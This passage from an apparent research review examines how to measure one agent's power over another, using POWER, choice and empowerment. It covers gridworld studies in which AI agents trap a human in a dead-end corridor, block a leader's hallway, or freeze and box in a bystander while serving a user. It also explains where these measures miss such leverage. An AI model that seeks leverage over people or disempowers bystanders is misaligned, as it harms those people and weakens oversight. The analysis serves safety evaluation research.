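Tarsney uses the first two cases. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome, so neither option is more powerful for both. The third row is the one-shot version of POWER with uniform rewards, under which the two options tie. Tarsney also considers averaging the highest probability the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes. This would also provide a complete ranking, and the two options tie again, at about 0.65.

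Any ranking of such a pair by a single power score therefore depends on the assumed goals, not just the situation. Some comparisons hold for any distribution over goals. When the keeper shuts the gate, for example, it removes some of the picker's lotteries and adds none, so the picker is no better off under any goal and worse off under some. But if an agent closes one path for its co-player and opens another, the sign of the change in POWER may depend on the distribution, so researchers should try several distributions before reporting that the co-player gained or lost.

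Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty does at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever its goals. A single score is therefore most reliable in extreme cases. Tarsney thinks the convergence results may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world of many agents where none comes close to absolute power.

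### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the use of Turner and colleagues' theorems as evidence that advanced AI will permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad's first objection is that POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to benefit humanity can also seek POWER, so the theorems don't show that agents will try to disempower anyone. Similarly, a high POWER score for one agent means that it could achieve many things, but an observer still has to check what happens to everyone else's POWER.

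A second objection, the Dreamland Problem, concerns how the modeller defines the states. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, which is one reason most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. We could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but argues that if it is right, counting states is no longer a good guide to what agents will do.

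The effect on the score can be large. With independent uniform rewards, a single shutdown state has a POWER of 0.5. If Dreamland has 99 states and the agent can stay in any of them or move between them in one step, POWER is 0.99, the average of the largest of 99 draws. This objection is probably Thorstad's most serious for anyone who wants to measure power over others. An agent that locked its co-player in a room could appear to have empowered the co-player if the model described the room in enough detail. One remedy is to assign rewards only to differences that could matter to the co-player, but someone then has to decide which differences count.

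Thorstad's third objection is that the theorems rely on counting permutations of an agent's rewards, which reveals little about the goals a trained agent will have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doubts he could easily have ended up with these values swapped, however many harmful actions were added to the list. Turner raises a related concern in a note on the copy of Stavrianos and Turner's post on his own site. He calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, because rewards shape what an agent learns and need not match its goals.

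These last doubts count more against predictions of behaviour than against POWER as a measure of ability. Turner and colleagues show that the state with more POWER is not always the one more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with a POWER of 2/3, and moving to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3. A safety test for leverage does not need to predict what the powerful agent wants, since Dahl's kind of power does not depend on intentions. The test does need a reasonable set of goals for the affected agent, because averaging over goals that no co-player would ever have could hide the loss of the few options that agent cares about.

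## POWER in gridworlds with a human and an AI agent

POWER in a one-shot game is calculated with the other players' strategies held fixed. When a game lasts many steps and the agents could have many different goals, researchers need a rule for which policies go with which goals. The obvious rule, that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, may not give POWER a single value, because a game can have several equilibria with different returns. In the gate game, the picker's return at equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 2.71, so its POWER has no definite value until researchers choose an equilibrium.

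In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) avoided this choice by training the agents one after the other. Their post is the last in a three-part sequence, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, about whether AIs that learn faster than humans will compete with them by default. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources.

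### Training the human first

The experiments take place on small grids, where a "human" agent and an "AI" agent move at the same time. Both are simple programs, and the names refer to the order in which they learn. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent, R_H for the human and R_A for the AI, from a joint distribution that determines how closely their goals are related.
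2. Make the AI agent move at random, and find the human's best policy π_H for R_H in that situation.
3. Freeze π_H, and find the AI agent's best policy π_A for R_A against it.
4. Work out each agent's expected return from every state under π_H and π_A, and average the results over many draws of the reward functions.

The two scores are then

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s) ]

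POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V_A(s | π_H, π_A) − R_A(s) ],

where V_H and V_A are the agents' expected returns from state s. These are the formulas in the sequence's appendix. The main text subtracts R_A in both, which is clearly a slip, though it makes no difference when the two agents' rewards have the same average.

Harris and Suo chose this order to represent a human who learns to live in nature before any powerful AI exists, followed by an AI that learns so quickly that the human's policy seems fixed. Apart from ties, this order gives one pair of policies for each pair of goals, so POWER has a definite value again.

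However, the two scores measure different things. The AI agent's POWER is the most it could get against this particular human, averaged over its goals. The human's POWER is what it gets from a policy it learned before the AI agent was trained, which may no longer be its best. A low score for the human could mean that the AI agent has restricted what the human can do, or only that the human hasn't adapted.

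A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose there are two rooms, and at each step each agent chooses which room to be in next. There are four ways for the agents to occupy the rooms, and each agent has a separate reward for each one, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. While the AI agent moves at random, the human does best by going to the room where its two possible rewards have the higher average, and staying there. The AI agent then learns where the human will be and chooses whichever room gives it the higher reward. The scores depend on how the agents' goals are related:

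| AI agent's goals | Human's POWER | AI agent's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the human's | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated to the human's | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Opposite to the human's | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The AI agent has the same abilities in each row, but the human's POWER varies from 0.45 to 0.78. With unrelated goals, the human's POWER is 0.62, the same as if the AI agent had kept moving at random, so training the AI agent does not reduce the human's POWER on average in this case. If the human could learn again while the AI agent kept its policy, the human's POWER would rise to 0.67.

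### Nine cells and 81 joint positions

The smallest grid in the sequence is 3 × 3. The agents can pass through each other and occupy the same cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint positions. As in the two-room example, every joint position has its own reward for each agent, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The researchers found the optimal policies with value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of each state until the values stop changing.

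When both agents had identical goals, the human's POWER was higher if either agent was near the centre, where it had more places to go. The AI agent's position mattered more than the human's. The human's POWER was 0.9139 when the human was in the centre and the AI agent was in a corner, and 0.9206 when their positions were reversed. The AI agent was better at pursuing their shared goal because it had learned to work with the human's policy, while the human had only learned to work around random movement.

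The correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 positions was exactly 1. It had to be, because both agents received the same rewards at the same times. A high score for the human isn't evidence of safety, because the human scored highest where it relied most on the AI agent, and the calculation doesn't cover what would happen if the AI agent's goals changed.

When the agents' goals were unrelated, the human preferred the AI agent to have fewer options. The human had more POWER when it was in the centre and the AI agent was in a corner than when both were in the centre. The AI agent also had more POWER near the centre, but the human's position hardly affected the AI agent's POWER. The correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

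Harris and Suo called this pattern instrumental misalignment by default. Two agents show it if their rewards are uncorrelated but their POWER is negatively correlated. This is a narrower use of "misalignment" than usual. Thorstad finds that common definitions of the word involve goals or behaviour that are unintended or undesirable from a human perspective, whereas here the AI agent's goals are merely unrelated to the human's.

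### A maze with a dead end

The researchers then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells, still with unrelated goals, and compared two rules about sharing cells. Letting the agents share a cell, as before, gives 961 joint positions. Forbidding it leaves 930, and an agent standing in a corridor can then block the other.

They also varied the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.1, a reward three steps away counts a hundredth as much as a reward at the next step, and with γ = 0.99 it counts 98% as much. When Harris and Suo put a single agent in the same maze, a very short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted agent had the most POWER in a few cells near the centre of the whole maze.

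The correlations between the two agents' POWER were:

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell therefore made the correlation less negative for short-sighted agents and more negative for far-sighted ones.

Short-sighted agents that cannot share a cell have a reason to keep apart, because both lose options when they stand next to each other. In one comparison, the human's position stayed the same while the AI agent was either beside the human in a corridor or at a junction elsewhere. When the two could share a cell, the human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI agent in the corridor and 0.653 with it at the junction. When they could not, the AI agent in the corridor stood in the human's way, and the figures were 0.640 and 0.651. The AI agent's POWER was also lower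 when the two were adjacent.

With far-sighted agents, the new rule let the AI agent trap the human in a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right by standing at the entrance. The human's POWER was much lower in the two cells where this could happen, if the AI agent was close enough to reach the entrance in time. The AI agent's POWER was highest in exactly these positions.

While trying different discount factors, the researchers noticed that signs of the trap appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised them. They don't show the data, but the observation suggests that an evaluator who measured POWER with too short a horizon could miss the trap.

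The AI agent scored highest when it was two steps away from being able to block the corridor, not when it was blocking it. A reader of the first post had asked about a car buyer who publicly commits to paying at most $5,000, when both sides would have accepted any price up to $10,000. The buyer has fewer options but seems to have more power. Harris replied that the corridor was a similar case, since the AI agent has to give up freedom of movement to restrict the human's. In this maze, the AI agent preferred to keep its options open, but it valued being able to block the human. Its POWER therefore reflected an ability it might never use. Effective empowerment and the influence reward can miss such an ability.

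### The same correlation with and without a trap

This corridor is the clearest example of dangerous leverage in the sequence. Once the AI agent is at the entrance, the human cannot get out, whatever it does. The human could have stayed away from the corridor, but its policy came from a world where the AI agent moved at random and so was unlikely to block anyone for long.

The correlation is a poor way to detect this leverage. When the agents could not share a cell, it was −0.45 both for short-sighted agents, which mostly avoided each other, and for far-sighted agents, where one could trap the other. It was more negative, at −0.54, for short-sighted agents that could walk through each other, even though physical trapping was impossible in that setting.

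The trap affects only a handful of the 930 joint positions, and the correlation gives every position the same weight, including ones the agents would seldom reach. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If moving the AI agent towards the centre always lowered the human's POWER by 0.001, the correlation could be just as negative as if it lowered it by 0.5. Harris and Suo found the trap in maps of each agent's POWER in every position. The useful measure of leverage is probably how far the human's POWER falls in the worst positions.

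A positive correlation can hide conflict in the same way. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing the video game Minecraft, who might help each other by building things together. Their POWER could be positively correlated overall even though they compete for particular resources, such as gold, since a block that one friend has mined is no longer available to the other.

### Conflict without contact

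Harris and Suo found it remarkable that agents with unrelated goals came into conflict on the small grid even though neither could touch or block the other. They explain in a footnote that the agents still interacted indirectly, by changing the rewards available to each other. Every joint position had its own independent reward, so when the AI agent moved one cell, the human faced a new set of rewards for the cells around it. A cell worth 0.9 to the human with the AI agent in one corner might be worth 0.1 with the AI agent one step to the side.

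We can calculate the effect for agents that care only about the next step. Suppose the human has k cells to choose from and the AI agent has m. The human learned against random movement, so it values each of its k cells at the average of m rewards, one for each place the AI agent might go, and picks the cell with the highest average. An average of more numbers tends to be closer to 1/2, so the highest of the k averages falls as m rises. With k = 4, the human's POWER is 0.673 if the AI agent has three choices and 0.649 if it has four.

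The AI agent knows which cell the human will choose, so it takes the best of its own m rewards there. Its POWER is m/(m + 1), which is 0.75 with three choices and 0.8 with four, and does not depend on how many choices the human has. This matches the finding that the AI agent's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, and Harris and Suo's suggestion that the AI agent was exploiting a predictable human.

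An extra option for the AI agent therefore raises its POWER and lowers the human's, even though the AI agent has taken nothing from the human and has no interest in harming them. If each agent can stay in place or move to a neighbouring cell, the same calculation gives a correlation of about −0.6 across the 81 positions on the small grid. The drop from 0.673 to 0.649 is also close to the drop from 0.680 to 0.653 in the maze with γ = 0.1, where the AI agent moved from a corridor to a junction. Most of the measured conflict between short-sighted agents probably comes from this averaging.

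If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, the AI agent's position would have no effect on the human's return, whatever the discount factor. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, so the correlation between them across all 81 positions would be exactly zero.

People care where others are and what they are doing, so rewards that depend on both agents aren't unreasonable. But it is a strong assumption that every small move by one agent completely changes what the other wants. The modeller's choice of states, and of how rewards vary between them, can also determine the result in Thorstad's Dreamland Problem.

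The trap in the maze depends less on this assumption, because a blocked corridor restricts the human under any reward function. But the assumption probably affects how much the AI agent gains from blocking. When its reward depends on where both agents are, some of its goals require the human to be in a particular place, and blocking is the only way to keep the human there. If its reward depended only on its own position, the AI agent would have little reason to block the corridor unless it wanted the cell at the entrance or wanted to keep the human out of its way. Rerunning the maze with rewards of this kind would show how much of the effect remains.

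### Where the 0.2 threshold comes from

The researchers also tested how similar the agents' goals had to be for the conflict on the small grid to disappear. They gave the AI agent the human's reward function with probability β and an unrelated one with probability 1 − β, so the correlation between the two agents' rewards was β. The correlation between their POWER rose from about −0.5 at β = 0 to 1 at β = 1, crossing zero at about β = 0.2.

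The experiment varied β, the probability that the AI agent had exactly the same goals as the human. At β = 0.2, one AI agent in five shares all of the human's goals and the other four have unrelated goals. No single agent is partly aligned, so the result doesn't mean that an AI has to share about a fifth of a person's values.

This way of mixing the goals also determines the shape of the curve. Each agent's POWER at a given position is a weighted average of its values in the two extreme cases:

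POWER_β = β · POWER₁ + (1 − β) · POWER₀

The intermediate experiments therefore add no information beyond the two extremes. The crossing point depends on how widely POWER varies across positions at each extreme. If it varies more when the goals are identical, a small β is enough to cancel the negative correlation. Harris and Suo say that the curve depends strongly on the method of mixing, and that theirs is only one of many. If they had given every AI agent a noisy copy of the human's rewards, for example, the crossing point might have been quite different.

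They also call the correlation between rewards a crude measure of how well two agents' goals agree, and say that nobody should use it in a real application. Suppose the human assigns 100 outcomes evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The AI agent assigns the same values to 99 of them, but it values the human's worst outcome at 1.01, slightly more than any other. The correlation is about 0.94, yet an AI agent that can choose freely will pick the outcome the human likes least.

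### The starting policy and other limits

The human's policy, and so its POWER, depends on how the AI agent behaves before it is trained. All the published two-agent experiments start with an AI agent that moves at random. Harris and Suo mention early tests, not shown, in which the starting policy affected the results fairly strongly. The AI agent could usually exploit a human more easily later if the human had trained against a fixed, predictable pattern of movement rather than random movement. A plausible reason is that a human that has only met a predictable partner can rely on it completely.

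A low POWER score may therefore be partly due to the human's training. To separate this from the AI agent's influence, researchers could fix the AI agent's policy, let the human learn again, and measure how much POWER the human recovers. In the two-room example, it would recover 0.05. They could then compare the human's POWER after this adaptation with its POWER after adapting to a randomly moving AI agent. Any remaining loss would be closer to dangerous leverage.

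The assumption that one agent learns far faster than the other also limits where the measure applies. In the comments on their second post, the researchers say that it reveals little about a chess game between well-matched opponents, where having more mobile pieces helps a player respond to surprises. They agree with a reader that their setting suits the extreme case of a completely dominant AI better than a period when humans and AIs are still adapting to each other. The AI agent also learns with full knowledge of the human's policy, while the human learns as if no trained AI agent would ever exist, so neither has to plan under uncertainty about the other.

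Harris and Suo write that their work "falls far short of a comprehensive study" and that their conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples". The posts present only a small handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They regard the results as proof that these effects can occur. They think instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust, but say they could be wrong.

Changing the distribution of rewards is the most relevant to measurement of the extensions they suggest. In their experiments, rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an agent in almost any part of the grid has a worthwhile reward nearby. They point out that real rewards are sparser and often follow a power law, in which a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest. If only a few positions were worth much, controlling the route to one of them could matter more than the average number of options. However, an AI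 agent with unrelated goals would also be less likely to seek the same positions as the human.

The researchers also released their code as POWERplay, an open-source toolkit that calculates POWER for one or two agents. LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* page dates the release to 24 October 2022, ten days after the last post. The toolkit includes functions for reproducing every figure in the sequence, and its developers hoped that a graduate student with some Python experience could start doing so within an hour. No independent replication of the two-agent results appears to have been published. Rerunning the original code would mainly check the arithmetic, so it would be more useful to change the rewards, the starting policy and the maze, and check whether the AI agent still gains from trapping the human.

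## Options and empowerment left to a bystander

Calculating POWER requires choosing a set of goals for the affected agent. Other researchers avoid this by measuring the agent's options, since an agent that can reach more states can probably do better at whatever it wants. Option value counts the states an agent can reach, while empowerment depends on how far the agent's own actions determine which of those states it ends up in. Both describe "power to", but if an agent's score drops because another agent behaved differently, the drop is a sign of the other agent's "power over" it.

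### Counting reachable states

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted to train one agent to help another, the leader, without knowing what the leader wanted. They rewarded the helper for increasing the leader's choice, which they defined in three ways:

- Discrete choice: the number of different states the leader could be in after n steps.
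- Entropic choice: the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, −Σ p(s) · log p(s), which is higher when more states are likely.
- Immediate choice: the entropy of the leader's next action. This equals entropic choice for n = 1 if every action leads to a different state.

Suppose a picker can end up in any of four cells after three steps, with a 97% chance of one cell and a 1% chance of each of the others. Its discrete choice is 4 and its entropic choice is 0.24 bits. If all four cells were equally likely, its discrete choice would still be 4, but its entropic choice would be 2 bits.

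Immediate choice is the easiest of the three to calculate, but it can fall when the agent's situation improves. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader usually takes the most valuable action. In a common version of this assumption, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the action's value. With no apples, a picker that can go left or right goes each way half the time, so its immediate choice is 1 bit. If an apple worth 2 appears on the left, the picker goes left with probability 0.88 and its immediate choice drops to 0.53 bits.

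The state includes both agents' positions, so a helper could raise the total entropy just by moving unpredictably. To prevent this, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the leader's entropic choice given the helper's actions. On their grids, they simplified this by assuming that the helper would stay still for the next n steps.

### A helper that blocks the way

The first tests took place on small grids. The leader learned to reach an apple while the helper moved at random, then kept its policy fixed while the helper learned. In one grid, a door between the leader and the apple stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that had a long enough horizon n and gave enough weight to future rewards went to the switch and stayed there.

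In another grid, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow hallway. The leader needed no help, so the best thing the helper could do was keep out of the way. It did so with a long horizon, but with a short horizon and a high discount factor, it stood at the entrance and shut the leader out. A cell in a hallway has few neighbours, so the leader's choice score was lower there than in the open, and the helper kept the score high by keeping the leader from the apple.

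This is a serious failure for a measure of power over others, because an observer who looked only at the leader's choice would conclude that the helper had been useful, when it had actually made the leader lose its entire reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend a long horizon and a high discount factor, which worked in both grids. But researchers can only check that a horizon is long enough if they know what the leader is trying to reach.

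An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, was even more sensitive to the horizon. Its agent opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5 steps and stayed out of the hallway only with horizons of 1 or 2, so n = 2 was the only horizon from 1 to 12 that gave the right behaviour in both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that, in practice, the method maximises a mixture of the two agents' empowerment.

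Choice did better in larger games. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader had 55.3% of the maximum immediate choice and earned 94.3% of the maximum reward. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 19.1% and 4.0%. A helper trained to raise the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained to raise the leader's immediate choice protected it better than helpers trained on its reward, probably because the leader's choice changed at every step, while the main penalty came only when a pursuer caught it.

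In another game, which had no movement, a helper handed out three types of resource to two consumers that each wanted only two of them. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper assigned resources at random, 8% when it knew their preferences, and 7% to 8% when it maximised their choice. Choice therefore seems to be a reasonable proxy for reward in many situations, but the hallway case shows that it can fail badly when the agent's goal is in a confined place.

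### Who decides where the agent ends up

An agent can keep all of its options while losing control over them. Suppose a picker stands in front of two gates and presses a button for the one it wants to go through, choosing each gate half the time. A keeper can override the button and toss a coin to decide which gate opens.

| How often the keeper overrides | States the picker can reach | Entropic choice (bits) | Entropic choice given the keeper's action (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
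|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Always | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the picker still goes through each gate half the time, but its button no longer does anything. The number of reachable states and the ordinary entropic choice don't change. The version of entropic choice that Franzmeyer and colleagues used does fall, because once we know which gate the keeper opened, the picker has nothing left to decide. But if a storm or a third agent chose the gate at random instead, this version would stay at 1 bit.

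Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later state:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a₁, …, a_n) of I( A₁, …, A_n ; S_n | s ).

Here I is mutual information, and S_n is the agent's state after it has taken n actions from state s. The maximum is over every way of choosing the sequence of actions, so it does not depend on how the agent actually behaves. When the keeper overrides half the time, the picker gets the gate it chose with probability 0.75, and its button presses can convey at most 0.19 bits.

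Franzmeyer and colleagues show that if an agent picks actions according to its own policy, the mutual information used to define empowerment equals the agent's entropic choice minus H(S_n | A), the uncertainty about where it will end up given its actions. In a deterministic environment with no other agents, that uncertainty is zero, so the mutual information equals entropic choice. Other agents create such uncertainty, so the difference between choice and empowerment matters most when measuring one agent's power over another.

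Effective empowerment replaces the maximum with the policy the agent follows. It is easier to estimate, since an observer needs only a record of what the agent did and what happened next. But a picker that always presses the left button has an effective empowerment of zero in every row of the table. The score stays at zero when the keeper disables the button, even though the picker then ends up at the wrong gate half the time. The influence reward has the same weakness with agents that never vary their behaviour, but with effective empowerment it is the victim's fixed behaviour that keeps the loss from showing in the score.

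### A user, a bystander and an assistant

Yang and colleagues used empowerment to study how an AI assistant can harm people it is not trying to help. In their model, an assistant serves a user who shares an environment with a bystander. The user and the bystander have separate goals, and neither one's reward depends on the other's success. Most of the assistants do not know either person's goal, so they try to help the user by increasing the user's empowerment or choice. The bystander counts as disempowered if the assistant increases the user's empowerment and reduces the bystander's.

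"Less" requires a comparison, so the theory includes a reference policy for the assistant. Let J_B(π) be the bystander's empowerment, accumulated over an episode, when the assistant follows policy π. The bystander's loss is then

J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A),

where π_A is the assistant's actual policy and π_ref is the reference.

The theorem concerns local trade-offs, which Yang and colleagues define as actions that raise the user's empowerment by at least δ_U and lower the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η be the total extra weight that the assistant's policy gives to such actions compared with the reference policy. The proof divides the bystander's loss of empowerment into a part due to trade-off actions and a part due to everything else the assistant does differently. Each extra trade-off action lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least δ_B, so together they lower it by at least η · δ_B.

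For example, suppose that over an episode the assistant takes five more trade-off actions than the reference policy would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.1 bits. The five extra actions lower it by at least 0.5 bits in total. If the rest of the assistant's behaviour restores 0.2 bits, the bystander still has a net loss of at least 0.3 bits.

The theorem is nearly trivial, since enough small losses add up to a large one unless something offsets them. It is still useful because it does not assume any hostility or any conflict between the two people's goals. An assistant that consistently prefers actions that are good for its user will disempower the bystander wherever those actions tend to harm the bystander. An auditor could therefore look directly for actions that help the user and harm the bystander. The auditor would also have to look for actions that harm the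 bystander without helping the user, because these do not count as trade-offs.

### How the grids estimate empowerment

Yang and colleagues tested the idea in Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. They published an algorithm for estimating a person's empowerment in a given state:

1. Start from the state and make the person take one particular action while everyone else moves at random.
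2. Let everyone, including the person, move at random until step H, and record the person's position.
3. Repeat this many times for each action to find how likely each final position is.
4. For each action, take the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its final positions from the average over all actions, then average these divergences with equal weight on each action.

The result is the mutual information between a single action and the person's position H steps later. Full empowerment instead considers a planned sequence of actions and searches for the best way of choosing them. Effective empowerment uses the policies that the agents actually follow, whereas here those policies only determine which states the agents reach.

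This helps with bystanders who have fixed habits, because a person who always walks straight to a goal can still get a positive score. But the estimate ignores what the assistant will do next. If the assistant is standing in a hallway that the bystander needs, the estimate is the same whether the assistant is passing through or will stay there for the rest of the episode, because the simulation moves the assistant at random in both cases. The estimator therefore registers a box that the assistant has pushed into the hallway better than it registers an assistant that blocks the hallway itself.

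### Four assistants

The first version of the paper compared four assistants, each on a grid the researchers designed by hand. The user started in a corner behind boxes, and the bystander was free to move through a narrow hallway.

| Assistant | What it can do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk around, and push or pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box that shut the bystander in and never pulled it back |
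| Push Adjacent | Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | It helped the user less but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree |
| Move Any | Move any box by one cell, without a body of its own | It strongly disempowered the bystander |
| Move Any and Freeze | The same, and also freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

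Yang and colleagues trained each assistant with four different objectives, none of which used the two people's goals. The bystander lost empowerment under all four, and the effects were statistically significant on every grid.

In the first grid, the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone. The harm was therefore avoidable, but the assistant had no reason to avoid it because its objective did not include the bystander. The freezing assistant is more worrying because freezing became more common as the user's empowerment rose, even though nothing in its training rewarded it for interfering with the bystander. Presumably a bystander that cannot move is less likely to get in the user's way.

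Comparing the first two assistants suggests that limiting an assistant's abilities is a poor way to protect a bystander. The assistant that could not pull was less useful to the user, about as harmful to the bystander, and unable to undo its own mistakes. However, one grid per assistant is thin evidence for a general rule, and all four grids had a bottleneck, which Yang and colleagues say disempowerment requires.

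### From 27% to 96% of layouts

The 2026 revision uses automatically generated layouts and reports disempowerment in 27% to 96% of them. Whether it occurred depended strongly on the layout and on the assistant's objective and capability.

The generator places walls at random and looks for a cell with few ways out where the user can start. It puts boxes next to that cell to trap the user and chooses a goal that the user could reach if the boxes were gone. It then gives the bystander a start and a goal with a clear path between them, and places the remaining boxes away from that path. If the bystander's goal is no longer reachable, it tries again.

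Every layout therefore begins with a trapped user, who has a lot to gain from the assistant, and a bystander with an open route, who has something to lose. This makes the layouts a good test of whether an assistant will sacrifice a bystander, but the percentages do not show how often disempowerment would occur in environments not selected this way. A bystander who started behind boxes might gain from the same assistant.

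The paper also reports results for 110 layouts that have the same walls, boxes and starting positions and differ only in where the goal and a key are placed. A person must pick up the key before entering the goal. An assistant with the Push/Pull abilities, trained to maximise the user's empowerment, disempowered the bystander in 106 of the layouts (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there.

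Yang and colleagues conclude that the spatial layout, rather than conflict between the two people's goals, causes disempowerment. That is plausible, but the assistant in this test never observed the goals, so it could hardly have responded to them. The 106 layouts are also variations on one map with one bottleneck. They show that the result does not depend on where the goal is, which is weaker evidence than the same result on 106 different maps would be.

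The researchers classified a layout as disempowering if the user's average empowerment was higher in the last five rounds of training than in the first five and the bystander's was lower. This rule counts any loss, however small. If an assistant reliably helped the user, and the bystander's score only fluctuated at random, about half of all layouts would count. A rate of 96% is far too high for such fluctuations to explain. A rate of 27% would be weak evidence of systematic harm unless the losses were also large.

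### Lost empowerment and lost reward

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which helped the bystander more than they expected. In about half (the paper gives both 48% and 52%) of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's empowerment was 2.08% higher with the new assistant than with one that acted at random. In the rest, it was 0.59% lower, which was not a significant difference.

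Rewards moved in the same direction as empowerment. Compared with the assistant that served only the user, the joint assistant significantly raised the bystander's reward and significantly lowered the user's. This is the best evidence in the paper that an empowerment score reflects something the bystander would care about. But the result is an average over many layouts, and empowerment and reward can differ widely in any one layout.

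Suppose a bystander can choose freely among 16 cells, which gives it log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. If the assistant puts a box in the hallway and leaves 8 cells on the bystander's side, empowerment falls by 1 bit, but the bystander loses no reward if its goal is among those 8 cells. If the assistant instead puts a box on the goal, which the Move Any and Freeze grid allows, 15 cells remain and empowerment falls by only 0.09 bits, but the bystander's reward falls from 1 to 0.

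Empowerment treats every cell as equally important, so it is most useful when the bystander's goals are unknown or change often. When the bystander has one known goal, a better measure is how much harder the assistant has made that goal to reach.

The joint objective lowered the user's reward, which defeats part of the purpose of an assistant, although on the original map both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random. Yang and colleagues add that the assistant has to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many of them.

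### Sensitivity to the horizon

The horizon can change an empowerment score more than the assistant does. For an agent in a long corridor that can step left, step right or stay where it is, the algorithm above gives an empowerment of 1.58 bits for H = 1, 0.61 bits for H = 2 and about 0.08 bits for H = 10. The score falls because the later steps are random and increasingly obscure the effect of the first one.

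Empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it rises instead, because their definition allows the agent to plan. The agent can reach any of 21 cells in ten moves, so its empowerment is log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits.

Now suppose an assistant puts an immovable box in the corridor, two cells to the agent's right:

| Horizon | One-action estimate, before and after (bits) | Full empowerment, before and after (bits) |
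|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 → 1.58 | 1.58 → 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 2.32 → 2 |
| 10 | at most 0.08 to lose | 4.39 → 3.58 |

Neither measure detects the box at a horizon of one step. At ten steps, full empowerment drops sharply, but the one-action estimate was already so low that it could fall almost no further. With the one-action estimate, lengthening the horizon to detect distant obstacles could therefore hide them. Reporting the loss as a percentage would help somewhat, but small scores are also harder to estimate from a limited number of simulations.

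The choice of horizon affects the helper's behaviour as well as the score, as Franzmeyer and colleagues found in the hallway environment. Training one assistant in Disempower-Grid takes about three minutes on a desktop graphics card, so testing several horizons would take little time.

### Sensitivity to the reference policy

The loss also depends on what the assistant would otherwise have done. Suppose a bystander's empowerment is 2 bits if the assistant does nothing, 1.6 bits if it moves at random and knocks boxes about, and 1.5 bits after training. The loss is 0.5 bits compared with an idle assistant but only 0.1 bits compared with a random one.

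For the example grids, Yang and colleagues describe how the two people fared with an idle or a random assistant. To classify the 110 layouts, they instead compare against the assistant's own behaviour early in training, which is probably close to random. If random pushing already tends to block the hallway, this second comparison understates the harm.

An idle assistant seems the best reference for judging whether a bystander would be better off if nobody had deployed the system. But this comparison includes harm that no helpful assistant could have avoided. To isolate avoidable harm, researchers could instead compare the assistant with the policy that helps the user just as much and harms the bystander least. In the first example grid, that policy steps aside without pushing the box, so the bystander's whole loss was avoidable.

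None of these references measures dangerous leverage, because they all concern what the assistant did. An assistant that could freeze the bystander but has never done so causes no loss relative to an idle assistant. To measure its power, a researcher would have to compare the bystander's empowerment under the assistant's current policy and under its most harmful one. Li and Dennis make the same comparison with rewards. The researcher would also need an estimator that simulates the assistant's policy, since the published one makes the assistant act at random.

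### Other agents as interference

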